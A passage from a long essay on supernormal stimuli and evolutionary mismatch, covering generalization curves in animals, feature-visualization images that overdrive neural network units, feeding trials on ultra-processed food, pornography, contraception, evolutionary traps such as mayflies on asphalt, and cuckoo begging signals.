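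Suppose a familiar egg activates two cells at 0.6 and 0.4. Its overlap with itself is 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52. A brighter egg of the same colour might activate the cells at 0.9 and 0.6, and its overlap with the familiar egg is 0.54 + 0.24, or 0.78. On this measure the brighter egg matches the familiar egg better than the familiar egg matches itself. If the dull ground around the nest activates the cells at 0.3 and 0.2, subtracting each egg's overlap with the ground leaves 0.26 for the familiar egg and 0.39 for the brighter one. The response keeps rising for stimuli further along the straight line from the rejected stimulus (the ground) through the accepted one (the familiar egg), until the receptors reach their maximum response.

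Changing the colour of a light excites some cells more and others less, leaving the total excitation about the same. When the total is fixed, no other stimulus can overlap with a familiar one more than the familiar one overlaps with itself. The response therefore peaks at the familiar stimulus, and the peak moves only if there is a similar stimulus that the animal rejects.

A 1975 experiment on rats shows that the rising curve isn't simply a preference for stronger stimuli. The rats heard noise at 78 and 87 decibels, and one group was rewarded for responding to the louder noise, the other for responding to the quieter. In both groups the response increased from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and kept increasing beyond it. So the rats trained on the quieter noise responded more as it got quieter still. The same thing happens in the arithmetic above if the bright egg is the one to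 reject.

Some of the egg data fit this explanation well. Herring gulls consistently chose the lighter of two grey dummy eggs, but did not reliably prefer pure white. Ghirlanda and Enquist also suggest why ringed plovers preferred a white egg with black spots. If a plover has to tell its own speckled egg from plain sand or gravel, it should respond more strongly to anything that differs from the ground in the same way as the egg but by more. They also predict from this that plovers should prefer a normal egg to a plain one the colour of the nest, and that plain egg to a dark one with light spots. Koehler and Zagarus tested neither prediction, so the explanation is still provisional.

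In normal development, for example, zebra finches learn what males and females look like from their parents, whose beaks differ in colour. Males later prefer a female whose beak colour is slightly further from their father's than their mother's is.

Size, the feature that matters most for giant eggs, is harder to explain. A large egg covers receptors that a normal egg leaves pointing at the nest. Those receptors respond in the same way whether the bird is looking at a normal egg or at bare ground, so in the simplest version of the model they cancel out, and the large egg should get the same response as the normal one. *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* describes a similar problem. Rats trained with a black panel 50 centimetres wide responded more strongly to one 100 centimetres wide. The paper considers the idea that a wide panel contains everything in a narrow one and something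 extra. That would explain why the rats did not lose interest in the wider panel, but not why they responded to it more. A bird sees eggs from many distances, so large images may be partly familiar to it, which might explain its stronger response to large eggs. The evidence that responses rise with size is good, but the explanation is less complete than it is for brightness.

Ghirlanda and Enquist's later review, *A century of generalization* (2003), brought together experiments by ethologists and psychologists and found two main shapes of response curve. When a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, the curve is bell-shaped, and its peak is close to the familiar stimulus and not much higher than the response to that stimulus. When a change makes the stimulation more or less intense, the curve often keeps rising, and some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than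 any familiar one. The review reports the same patterns in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people, and in both learned and inherited responses.

Some researchers have found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. A pigeon learns which light to peck and which to reject over some hours in a box, while a gull inherits at least part of its preference from ancestors that met eggs and pebbles. Both end up responding most to something neither they nor their ancestors had met. I would not take this as proof that the same mechanism produces both. The laboratory evidence is also much stronger in that Hanson chose the light his pigeons learned to reject. For a wild bird, researchers have to guess the rejected stimulus, and they can easily settle on one (the nest, say, or a pebble) that happens to predict the observed preference.

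### Images that outdo natural ones

Artificial neural networks remove that guesswork, because researchers know exactly what they trained the network on. These networks are programs made of many simple units, each of which responds more to some patterns in its input than to others. Researchers can start with an image of random noise and change it in small steps that make a chosen unit respond more. The final image usually makes the unit respond more strongly than any natural image does. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that even very simple networks reproduce the generalization curves of animals, including the shifted peaks.

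Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, did the same to living nerve cells. They designed images using a network that modelled the visual system of monkeys. When monkeys saw these images, recorded activity in a middle stage of their visual system rose above the levels that natural images produce.

The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, responds more to faces than to other objects. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used a model that predicts brain-scan signals from what a person is watching. From each of five random starts, they adjusted an image over 3,000 steps to raise the predicted signal in the face area above that in the rest of the cortex. Every run produced an image with parts of a face, such as eyes, the ridge of a nose or the outline of a jaw. The best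 image had a predicted signal of 0.339, on a scale where zero is roughly average, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a real face, 0.039 for a line drawing of one and −0.020 for random noise.

The image is therefore about four times as effective as the photograph, but only in the model. Bladon and Bent did not scan anyone, and they tested only one photograph, when a search through thousands of faces might have found a much better one. Some excess is also almost inevitable, because natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible images. The strongest response to any image can't be lower than the strongest response to a natural one, and the two are equal only if the peak happens to fall on a natural image. The experiment does show how far above the photograph the peak may be, and that the image at the peak need not look much like a face. The clearest face from their runs did not have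 the highest score, and when they allowed colour, the predicted signal was almost the same (0.343) but came partly from a fine pink and teal texture laid over the face.

Nobody trained these networks to respond to such images, which did not exist until the search produced them. Their strong response is a by-product of how they extend what they learned to new inputs. Likewise, selection shaped the bird's response to eggs, pebbles and bare ground, and its preference for the giant egg is most likely a by-product of that response.

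Another explanation is that selection favoured a preference for large eggs as such, perhaps because within the normal range the larger eggs hatch stronger chicks. That may well be true, but it explains only the preference for a slightly larger egg. Explaining the preference for the giant still requires a response that continues past the largest natural egg. The two accounts lead to different predictions for a species whose false eggs were mostly too large. If the preference comes only from avoiding things that are too small, that species should have the opposite preference, as the rats did when the louder noise was the unrewarded one. If larger eggs are better eggs, it should still have some preference for larger ones.

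## Human cases: processed food, pornography and contraception

Barrett built her 2010 book on the fact that people make supernormal stimuli for themselves, whereas a gull meets a giant plaster egg only if an experimenter puts one out. She argues that human instincts for food, sex and defending territory suited life on the savannah 10,000 years ago, and that evolution has not had time to adjust them. Sugary drinks, French fries, huge-eyed stuffed animals and propaganda about menacing enemies now trigger these instincts more strongly than anything natural did. She blames supernormal stimuli for much of modern obesity, for addiction to television and video games, and for the violence of the last century's wars.

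Writers have used supernormal stimuli to explain both teddy bears and wars. The Belgian scholars Andreas De Block and Bart Du Laing object that writers who apply the idea to people mostly rely on Lorenz and Tinbergen's original theory, most of which ethologists have since abandoned. In that theory, an "innate releasing mechanism" in the nervous system detected the sign stimulus and set off a "fixed action pattern", a stereotyped movement. If people have no such mechanisms, it is unclear what it means to say that French fries trigger one.

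This is a fair objection to some of the popular writing, but the animals' preferences are real whether or not Lorenz explained them correctly. Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap account explains them without an innate releasing mechanism, and De Block and Du Laing want to rebuild the idea on newer research of this sort rather than drop it. Without Lorenz's explanation, though, the claim about people is more modest. Nobody has a list of inborn triggers that would predict what will overwhelm us, so researchers have to show, for each product, that people respond to it more strongly than to its natural counterpart.

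### What a mismatch claim has to show

A claim of evolutionary mismatch has three parts: the trait raised fitness in ancestral conditions, some feature of the environment that the trait relied on has since changed, and the trait now lowers fitness. Every trait has costs, so the third part requires a comparison. People with the trait must pass on fewer of their genes to later generations than they would with some plausible alternative, such as a weaker taste for sugar.

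Popular accounts tend to show that the environment changed and that people are harmed, but not that fitness fell. Barrett writes that our instincts now compromise "our health, safety, and sanity", but a trait can damage all of these without reducing fitness. Diabetes that begins at 60 shortens life after most people have finished having children. It reduces inclusive fitness mainly by limiting the help a person can give their children and grandchildren, which probably matters much less than having one fewer child. Condoms, by contrast, protect health but can reduce fitness by preventing births.

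One of Barrett's examples shows why the comparison matters. A hen keeps laying while the farmer takes her eggs, as many as 3,000 in a lifetime, and never hatches a chick. The tendency to keep laying has spread very successfully because farmers breed new hens from the families of good layers, although the drive seems to fail completely in the hen herself.

Mismatch and supernormal stimulation are also separate claims. The kibbutz children who lost sexual interest in unrelated companions had not encountered an exaggerated stimulus. A child who prefers a huge-eyed toy bear to a real animal may well be responding to a supernormal stimulus, but it is hard to see how the toy would reduce the number of descendants the child has.

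### The feeding trials

A liking for sugar and fat very probably helped people whose next meal was uncertain. Supermarkets have changed the supply of both, although foragers who find honey can also eat a great deal of sugar. Researchers who study the modern food supply usually use the NOVA system, which sorts foods into four groups by how, how much and why they were processed. The fourth group, ultra-processed food, consists of industrial formulations of cheap ingredients and additives with little whole food in them, such as breakfast cereals, sweets and mass-produced bread.

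*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomised trial to test whether ultra-processed food makes people eat more. The researchers admitted ten men and ten women, on average 31 years old and slightly overweight, to a research hospital at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 28 days. Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. Staff offered about twice the calories each person needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The researchers designed the two diets' meals to match in calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

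People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, and protein intake hardly changed. People gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed one. Some of the weight was probably water, because they also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet, but they gained 0.4 kilograms of body fat on it and lost 0.3 kilograms on the unprocessed diet.

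The trial was small, with twenty people over four weeks, and the effect may have been wearing off. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, note that intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day. They calculate that if this decline had continued, the gap between the diets would have nearly closed within two more weeks. But they assume that intake on the unprocessed diet would have stayed level, and it was also falling slightly. The gap was still 459 calories in the second week, which implies about 557 in the first. At that rate of decline, it would take nearly five more weeks to disappear. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both extend a two-week trend well beyond the data.

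A Japanese trial found a larger effect in an even smaller group. According to *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, nine overweight men ate 813.5 more calories a day during a week on ultra-processed food than during a week without it. The men knew which diet they were on, and the diets differed a lot in fibre.

Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial outside hospital, published in *Nature Medicine* as *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*. They gave 55 overweight or obese adults in England, 50 of them women, all the food for two eight-week diets, and again let them eat as much as they wanted. Participants normally got about two thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. Both trial diets followed the British government's healthy-eating advice, and people lost weight on both, 2.06 per cent of body weight on the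 minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one.

That difference of one percentage point favours the minimally processed diet, but its size depended on the order of the diets. It was nearly twice as large when the researchers compared only the first diet each group ate. Twelve people also dropped out, ten of them during the minimally processed diet, two in the break between diets and none during the ultra-processed one. The weight loss on the ultra-processed diet is harder to reconcile with Barrett's thesis. If processing itself made food irresistible, people who received almost nothing but ultra-processed food should not have eaten less than usual, yet by their own reports they ate about 290 fewer calories a day.

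Newer trials have not found a larger effect. In *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025), researchers fed 27 people aged 18 to 25 a fixed number of calories for two weeks, with either 81 per cent or none of the calories coming from ultra-processed food, and then let them eat freely from a buffet. The previous diet made no difference to how much the group as a whole ate. Those aged 18 to 21 did eat more after the ultra-processed diet, but that result came from an exploratory analysis of part of a small sample.

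Reviewers summarise the trials differently. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* describes them as converging on higher intake and less favourable weight. Rutigliani and colleagues point out that people on ultra-processed diets gained weight in some trials, stayed level in others and lost weight in the English one. Both descriptions are accurate, because the trials agree on how the diets compare but differ on whether people gained or lost weight. The comparison matters more for a claim about drives, and it suggests that people tend to eat somewhat more when their food is ultra-processed.

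### Why people ate more

Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that manufacturers engineer ultra-processed food to have supernormal appeal. Their results offer little support for this, because participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant, and the difference of 5 points on a 100-point scale could easily be chance. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* treats this result as a failure to confirm the early theory that people overeat such food because it is unnaturally delicious and does not fill them up.

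A rating of pleasantness is a weak test, though. Ethologists identify a supernormal stimulus by what the animal does, and Tinbergen's birds could not report how much they liked an egg. People in the hospital trial could not choose between the two diets, whereas the gulls could choose between eggs placed side by side on the rim of the nest. In the English trial, people rated the flavours of the ultra-processed diet higher, which is some evidence of a preference, but they lost weight on that diet.

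Energy density, the number of calories per gram, is a more promising explanation. The two hospital menus had the same energy density only if drinks are counted. The ultra-processed meals contained little fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in drinks, which added weight and lowered the average. The solid food in those meals had about 85 per cent more calories per gram than the solid food on the other menu. Drinks do little to make people feel full, so anyone who ate their usual weight of solid food would have taken in far more energy.

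People also ate faster on the ultra-processed diet, by about 17 calories a minute, perhaps because soft food needs less chewing. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested speed while holding processing roughly constant. They gave 41 adults in the Netherlands two diets for two weeks each. Both were about 95 per cent ultra-processed, but one used foods with textures that make people eat slowly. Participants believed the study was about types of protein. They liked the two diets equally, at about 70 on a 100-point scale, yet on average they ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow one, and 37 of the 41 ate less on it.

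The slow diet also contained less fat, but adjusting for fat changed the result only a little. Body weight did not differ between the diets, although people lost 0.43 kilograms of fat on the slow one. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* reports an 11-day trial with a similar design, in which people did not compensate later for eating less. Its discussion also cites earlier work in which texture affected intake from both minimally processed and ultra-processed meals. Softness is therefore common in ultra-processed foods but not unique to them.

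The protein-leverage hypothesis holds that people keep eating until they have had a roughly fixed amount of protein, so they eat more calories when protein is diluted. Protein made up 15.6 per cent of the calories on the unprocessed menu and 14 per cent on the ultra-processed one. Someone eating to reach a fixed amount of protein would therefore need 15.6/14, or about 1.11, times as many calories on the ultra-processed menu. For a person who eats 2,500 calories a day on the unprocessed menu, that is nearly 290 extra. Hall and colleagues calculated that protein leverage could explain at most about half of the excess. They also asked why people short of protein did not simply choose the foods that had more of it. One possible answer is that people cannot separate the protein in many ultra-processed foods from the other ingredients.

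People in the hospital trial ate more food but fewer calories on the unprocessed diet (HealthDay, *People on unprocessed diet eat more food but fewer calories*, 2026). Jeffrey Brunstrom and colleagues at the University of Bristol reanalysed the data and proposed a further mechanism, in which people have to eat a lot of vegetables and other bulky, low-calorie foods to get enough vitamins and minerals from an unprocessed diet, whereas ultra-processed food often supplies vitamins and calories together. Martin Warren of the Quadram Institute, a British food research centre, told the Science Media Centre that this was a compelling framework, but cautioned that the researchers devised the analysis after the trial had finished.

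These explanations are compatible, and researchers do not yet know how much each contributes. NIH researchers have completed a trial designed to separate two of them. The registry entry, copied in BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, lists 66 participants and four diets. Three of the diets are ultra-processed, of which one is high in energy density, one is high in both energy density and "hyperpalatable" foods, and one is low in both. No diet is high in hyperpalatable foods but low in energy density, so the trial can show what hyperpalatable foods add to an energy-dense diet but not what they do alone.

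If energy density and eating speed are the main causes of overeating, it may still be a mismatch, but in the mechanisms that end a meal. These seem to rely on cues such as the weight of the food and the time spent chewing it, which would have tracked energy better when food was bulky and tough. De Block and Du Laing had already conceded that overeating is "not necessarily the best example" of supernormal stimulation, since its cause may lie in the control of appetite and not in a preference for sweeter or fatter food. They kept the example because so many other writers use it.

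### Whether self-control helps

Barrett thinks people's great advantage over Tinbergen's birds is a brain large enough to recognise a supernormal stimulus and override the instinct. In the Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts*, she also recommends regulation to limit such stimuli where they threaten public health. *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, however, argues that our limited willpower evolved to deal with ancestral temptations, so it may cope badly with stronger ones, and that even people who resist successfully are worse off for having to.

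The idea that willpower runs down with use is disputed, but dietary trials tend to support a pessimistic view of willpower. Rutigliani and colleagues describe several trials that tried to persuade people to eat less ultra-processed food, most of which achieved little. In one trial, 350 overweight pregnant women received either counselling or usual care, and the counselled women ate no less ultra-processed food than the others. In a year-long trial, adults with obesity who aimed to get no more than 5 per cent of their calories from such food still got about 14 per cent, against about 20 per cent in the comparison group. In a 2026 trial of 167 Brazilian children, those who received extra sessions over nine months ate about one fewer ultra-processed item a day, with no effect on body mass index.

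Rutigliani and colleagues conclude that such trials barely tested whether the food causes weight gain, because people hardly changed what they ate. That failure to change their diets is the finding relevant to Barrett's remedy. The Dutch participants, by contrast, ate less on the slow diet without trying to or knowing that anyone wanted them to.

### Whether overeating costs offspring

So far all of this concerns calories and weight. A mismatch claim also needs fewer descendants, and here the evidence is thin.

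The most direct experiment is in *Effect of ultra-processed food consumption on male reproductive and metabolic health* (2025). Forty-three healthy men aged 20 to 35 each spent three weeks on an ultra-processed diet and three weeks on an unprocessed one. On the ultra-processed diet, they weighed more and had less follicle-stimulating hormone, which helps drive sperm production. Their sperm also tended to swim less well, but the difference was not conclusive. *Ultra-processed food intake and male reproductive function*, a review, warns against inferring infertility from these results, since three weeks does not cover a full cycle of sperm production and nobody measured pregnancies.

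*Consumption of Ultra-Processed Foods and Semen Quality in Healthy Young Men*, a study of 126 men in Italy, found lower sperm concentration and poorer motility in those who ate more ultra-processed food. The study was observational, and men who eat more of it may differ in other ways, such as how much they smoke or sleep.

Worse semen does not necessarily mean fewer children. A couple who want two children and take six months longer to conceive each of them will usually still have two. Obesity does make conception harder for some women, and severe obesity can prevent it, but childbearing also tends to add weight, so comparing heavy and thin women can mislead in either direction. Sean Byars and colleagues (2010) found that heavier women in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American health survey, had if anything slightly more children. Most of these women had their children before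 obesity became common, so the result may not hold today, but it shows that weight gain cannot be assumed to reduce fitness.

Food therefore meets two of the requirements fairly well, but does not clearly meet the one about fitness. Processed food harms people's health, and the drives behind overeating probably evolved in different conditions, but calling this a failure of a fitness proxy also requires evidence that it leads people to have fewer children.

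### Pornography

In the Harvard Gazette, Barrett describes pornography as subverting instincts intended for mating with people. The first part of the argument is sound. Sexual attraction to visible features led people to mates, and for most of human history the naked people they saw were nearly always real. Photographs and video displayed the same features without a potential mate present, and the internet made these images almost free.

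The neurosurgeon Donald Hilton (2013) argued that pornography is a supernormal stimulus that can alter the brain much as addictive drugs do. Nicole Prause and colleagues (2015) disputed this comparison. They found that the brains of people who reported trouble controlling their viewing had weaker electrical responses to sexual images than those of other viewers. They argued that addicts usually respond more strongly to cues of their drug. Supporters of the addiction model reply that heavy viewing may have dulled the response. Resolving this dispute would not tell us whether pornography is an evolutionary mismatch, because neither side measured how many partners or children viewers had.

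Survey data come a little closer. Samuel Perry and Cyrus Schleifer (2018) used repeated interviews with the same Americans over several years and found that married people who took up pornography between two interviews were nearly twice as likely as others to have divorced by the next. An unhappy marriage could easily lead to both the pornography and the divorce. Even if the pornography did cause some of the divorces, some divorced people remarry and have more children, so a higher divorce rate does not necessarily mean lower fitness.

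It is also unclear whether pornography is supernormal in the strict sense. Tinbergen's oystercatchers could choose between a giant egg and one the size of their own. A man who watches pornography alone is rarely choosing it over a willing partner. His alternative is often nothing, or an evening of effort with an uncertain outcome. He may watch because the images are immediate and easy to get, even if a real partner would excite him far more. Showing that the images are more attractive would require cases where both were equally available, and these are hard to arrange.

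Whether pornography reduces births depends mostly on what it replaces. More than 80 per cent of couples in which the woman is under 40 conceive within a year of regular unprotected sex. A couple who have sex half as often will usually take longer, but if they want a child they will probably still have one. If they use contraception, the sex that pornography replaces would not have led to a child anyway. Pornography would greatly reduce the number of children someone has only if it took away their urge to look for a partner, so that they found one much later or never. That may happen to some people, but a survey taken at one time can't distinguish those who stopped looking because of pornography from those who turned to it because they had not found anyone.

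### Contraception

Contraception clearly reduces births, because its purpose is to prevent pregnancy. Couples who use a condom or the pill still satisfy their sex drive with a real partner, but contraception weakens the link between sex and pregnancy. This doesn't require a stimulus stronger than a natural one, so contraception is not a case of supernormal stimulation, though writers often list it beside the giant egg.

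The first two requirements are easy to meet. Among people without contraception, wanting sex led to having babies, and an animal that wanted sex and then cared for its young did not need a separate plan to leave descendants. Reliable contraception let people have sex without having babies. In nearly all rich countries, women now have fewer than two children on average, far fewer than the Hutterites had.

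The requirement that the trait should now lower fitness needs more care. The sex drive contributes much less to fitness than it used to, but it probably still raises it. Someone with no interest in sex would be less likely to form a partnership and would have no accidental pregnancies, so they would probably leave fewer children on average than someone with an ordinary drive. The better comparison is with someone who has different motives, such as a person who wants as many children as possible and treats sex as a means to them. That person would leave more descendants than most people do. The mismatch therefore lies in the human combination of a strong, nearly universal desire for sex and a weaker desire for a large family that varies a good deal.

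Parents with two children can invest more in each of them, and the children may do better as a result. In poor conditions, spacing births may often save lives. But Anna Goodman and colleagues (2012) studied Swedish families over several generations and found that having fewer children did not increase long-run fitness. People with fewer children had descendants who were better off, but they had fewer descendants.

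Contraceptive technology can't be the whole cause, either. Birth rates in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before the pill, as couples used withdrawal and other old methods. Those methods had long been available, so people in France must also have come to want smaller families. The pill later made it much easier to act on that wish.

De Block and Du Laing's remaining objection is strongest here. They argue that exploiting the biases of a cultural species differs substantially from exploiting those of other animals. People copy one another's diets, ideals of beauty and family sizes, whereas a gull's preference for large eggs does not spread from colony to colony. A couple deciding whether to have a third child may be responding to their friends' choices, the cost of housing and the teachings of their religion. The Hutterites lived in the same modern world as their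 neighbours but had several times as many children. An explanation that mentions only an evolved sex drive and new contraceptives leaves out most of what separates the two groups.

Appeals to culture still don't show that people pursue fitness. If they did, knowledge would help them do it. The gull accepts a plaster egg because it can't tell it from a real one. If it could, and still wanted eggs, it would leave the dummy alone. Couples who use contraception know that sex can produce a child and use that knowledge to have sex without having one, and better information about reproduction has made people better at doing this.

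## Where inputs outside the selected range come from

Even outside experiments, an animal can meet something its ancestors never met. People may pave a road beside the stream where it breeds, or another species may evolve a signal that triggers one of its drives. The animal may also seek out or make the thing itself because a drive rewards it, which people do far more than any other species. These are all cases of "distribution shift", but they differ in how often the animal meets the misleading input and in whether selection can correct its response.

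### Roads, plastic sheets and beer bottles

Adult mayflies live for a few days at most, and in that time the females have to find water and lay their eggs on it. They find it by the way it reflects light. Daylight vibrates in all directions, but light reflected off smooth water is horizontally polarized, meaning it vibrates mostly horizontally. The degree of polarization ranges from 0 per cent (no preferred direction) to 100 per cent (all in one direction).

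*Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six species that laid eggs on a road beside a mountain creek near Budapest. To find out why, the researchers laid sheets of plastic, foil and cloth on the road at dusk and counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimetre square of each in 30 seconds. At the busiest moment of one evening, 166 landed on shiny black plastic and none on white plastic or foil. The sheets were equally warm, so temperature can't explain the difference. Darkness can't either, because a matt black cloth about as dark as the plastic attracted almost none. The plastic's reflections were 55 per cent polarized, compared with 9 per cent for the cloth's. When the researchers carried the plastic away flat, the swarm followed it. When they held it upright, so that its reflections were no longer horizontally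 polarized, the mayflies lost interest.

Kriska and colleagues call the asphalt's reflection a supernormal stimulus compared with the creek's, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on plastic. Light reflected from dry asphalt was about 31 per cent polarized. They give no single figure for the creek, where ripples and light returning from the stream bed made the polarization patchy. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, put natural water at 30 to 70 per cent, so the dry road was at the bottom of that range. The road may have had other advantages. Its reflections were evenly and always horizontally polarized, the sky above it was open, which mayflies need for mating, and its warmth prolonged the swarm by about 15 minutes. By contrast, a plastic sheet of a few square metres drew away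 all the mayflies swarming over the road for tens of metres around.

A female mayfly's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and every egg laid on asphalt dies. Many water insects land on an unsuitable surface, notice something wrong and leave, but these mayflies stayed and laid their eggs.

Some insects encountered shiny black surfaces that weren't water long before there were roads. Kriska and colleagues compare the road to the natural tar seeps at Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles, which trapped water insects in the Pleistocene. Most mayflies would never have met a tar seep, though, so a rule that led them to mistake tar for water had almost no effect on the average female's fitness. Roads made such surfaces common. A distribution shift can therefore consist entirely of a change in how often an input occurs, without any new kind of input.

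In the best-known example of an animal deceived by litter, male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that the brown glass and the light reflected by its small bumps resembled a female's pitted back. They set out four bottles on open ground and saw six males mount them. None left unless the researchers removed it. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) adds that one male held on while ants bit his genitals.

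Gwynne and Rentz showed that male beetles accept bottles, but they did not test whether males prefer them by offering a bottle and a female side by side. Biologists usually call such cases "evolutionary traps". Robertson and Horváth (2018), in *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, define a trap as a situation in which rapid change fools animals into preferring poor resources to better ones. The mayflies on plastic come close to meeting this definition. The beetles may meet it too, but the evidence from bottles alone is not enough to tell.

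It is also unclear how much the bottles harmed the beetles. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Gwynne explains that males lose little from an occasional mating error because sperm takes few resources to make, whereas females put much more into reproduction. If so, selection on males to be more discriminating would be weak. But Rentz recalls ants dragging beetles off the bottles and leaving pieces of them on the ground, and a male killed this way can't mate again. KUNC claims that the bottles reduced the beetle population and that brewers then removed the bumps, but gives no source for either claim.

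### Repair after a shift

Animals that respond less to a trap leave more offspring, so over many generations the response should weaken. The spindle ermine moth may be an example. Artificial light draws moths away from mates and food and exposes them to predators. Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert collected young caterpillars from five brightly lit urban sites and six dark rural ones in Switzerland and France, raised them in the same laboratory conditions, and released the adults in a large cage with a lamp trap at the far end. The urban moths' flight response to the lamp was 30 per cent weaker than that of the rural moths.

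Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, measured 680 of the same specimens and found that the urban moths had slightly smaller wings, with forewing area 3.9 per cent smaller in males. Moths with smaller wings were less likely to end up in the trap, though this tendency was weaker in males. Urban moths may therefore be trapped less often because they fly less, not because they are better at recognising a lamp. Flying less would also mean reaching fewer mates and food plants. Van de Schoot and colleagues note that urban moths might have become less mobile because leaving a small patch of habitat in a city is risky, even without lamps.

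It is also unclear whether the change is inherited. Tüzün, De Meester and Hölker (2025), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night*, point out that the caterpillars began life outdoors, so conditions there, or effects passed on by their mothers, might account for part of the difference. Researchers can rule this out by first breeding the animals in the laboratory for two or more generations. Studies that did so with a cricket and another moth found no sign of adaptation to artificial light, but they tested the timing of dormancy and other traits, not flight towards lamps.

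Australian blacksnakes are a better example of repair. People introduced cane toads to Australia in 1935, and the toads look enough like edible frogs that many predators eat them and die of the poison. According to *Choose your meals carefully*, blacksnakes in areas that toads have reached became less likely to try to eat one, less affected by the toxin, and less able to swallow a toad big enough to kill them. Only the first change affects what the snakes pursue, while the other two make attacking a toad less dangerous. Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported in 2006 that these changes took fewer than 23 generations. The two researchers also failed to teach snakes from toad-free areas to avoid toads, which suggests that the exposed snakes inherited their reluctance.

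The falcate orangetip, a North American butterfly, still lays eggs on garlic mustard, although its caterpillars can't survive on the plant. Garlic mustard is a Eurasian relative of the native mustards the caterpillars eat, and it has spread through North American woods since the nineteenth century. *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* classes it as a trap for the butterfly. The butterfly has one generation a year, so it has had far more generations than the snakes, which suggests that elapsed time is a poor guide to whether a population has adapted. Selection also needs some females to inherit a tendency to avoid the plant, and it works slowly if butterflies keep arriving from woods without garlic mustard.

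An unchanged response does not always mean that a trap persists. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues set out trays with strongly and weakly polarizing surfaces at four localities in western Mexico, from a nature reserve to a town. They estimated exposure to artificial polarizing surfaces by counting cars in satellite images, which showed none in the reserve and 257 in the town. They expected dragonflies and damselflies in the more exposed places to avoid the polarizing trays, but found few significant differences. Perhaps the insects could already tell the trays from water, or perhaps polarizing surfaces such as cars did them little harm. Of the insects recorded, 130 were male and six were female, and a male that perches on a car bonnet loses much less than a female that lays her eggs there.

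Kruitwagen, Beukeboom and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance*, modelled what happens to parasitoids, insects that lay their eggs in other insects, when an unsuitable host species invades. The parasitoids may evolve to avoid the new species, evolve the ability to develop inside it, or die out. Because nobody can study the drives of extinct species, surveys of living animals will tend to find the drives that selection repaired and the traps that never did much harm.

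### Signals that evolved to mislead

The Harvard Gazette paraphrases Barrett as saying that overstimulation for animals "can really only be found in the laboratory." In an interview about her book, Barrett wrote that animals encounter supernormal stimuli "mostly when an experimenter builds them". The mayflies are a counterexample to the Gazette's version, since nobody built the road to study them. Cuckoos are another, and their case doesn't involve people.

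A common cuckoo lays a single egg in the nest of a smaller bird such as a reed warbler. The chick pushes out the warblers' eggs or young and then needs about as much food as a brood of four warbler chicks. Rebecca Kilner, David Noble and Nicholas Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent–offspring communication and their exploitation by the common cuckoo*, found that reed warbler parents judge how hungry their brood is from the total area of open mouths they see and from how fast the chicks call. A cuckoo chick's mouth is bigger than a warbler chick's but smaller than four of them combined. The cuckoo makes up the difference by calling extremely fast, so that it sounds like a nest full of hungry chicks.

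In an earlier experiment, the same researchers replaced the cuckoo with a single blackbird or song thrush chick of similar size. The warblers brought it less food than they would have brought a cuckoo. When the researchers played recordings of cuckoo calls beside the nest, the warblers brought more.

A cuckoo chick calls faster than any single warbler chick, so its call is supernormal compared with one chick's but not with a whole brood's. The parents work about as hard for it as they would for four chicks of their own. This is an example of Tinbergen's heterogeneous summation in the wild.

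The Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chick in Japan uses a false visual signal instead. It has a patch of bare yellow skin under each wing, the same colour as the inside of its mouth. When it begs, it raises a wing and shakes the patch beside its open beak, and some foster parents try to put food into the patch. Keita Tanaka and Keisuke Ueda dyed the patches black and found that the foster parents brought less food (*Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo nestlings simulate multiple gapes for begging*, 2005).

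Animals also exploit the drives of their own species. The male water mite *Neumania papillator* courts by trembling his legs, making vibrations like those of the small crustaceans that females eat. The female turns and grabs him, and he then begins to deposit sperm for her. Biologists call this a sensory trap, a courtship signal that triggers a response that evolved for another purpose. Unlike the reed warbler, the female mite may lose nothing by it, since she needs to mate anyway. Female fiddler crabs probably gain from a sensory trap. They approach the sand hoods that males build beside their burrows because the hoods look like shelter, and sheltering there makes them safer from predators while they search for a mate.

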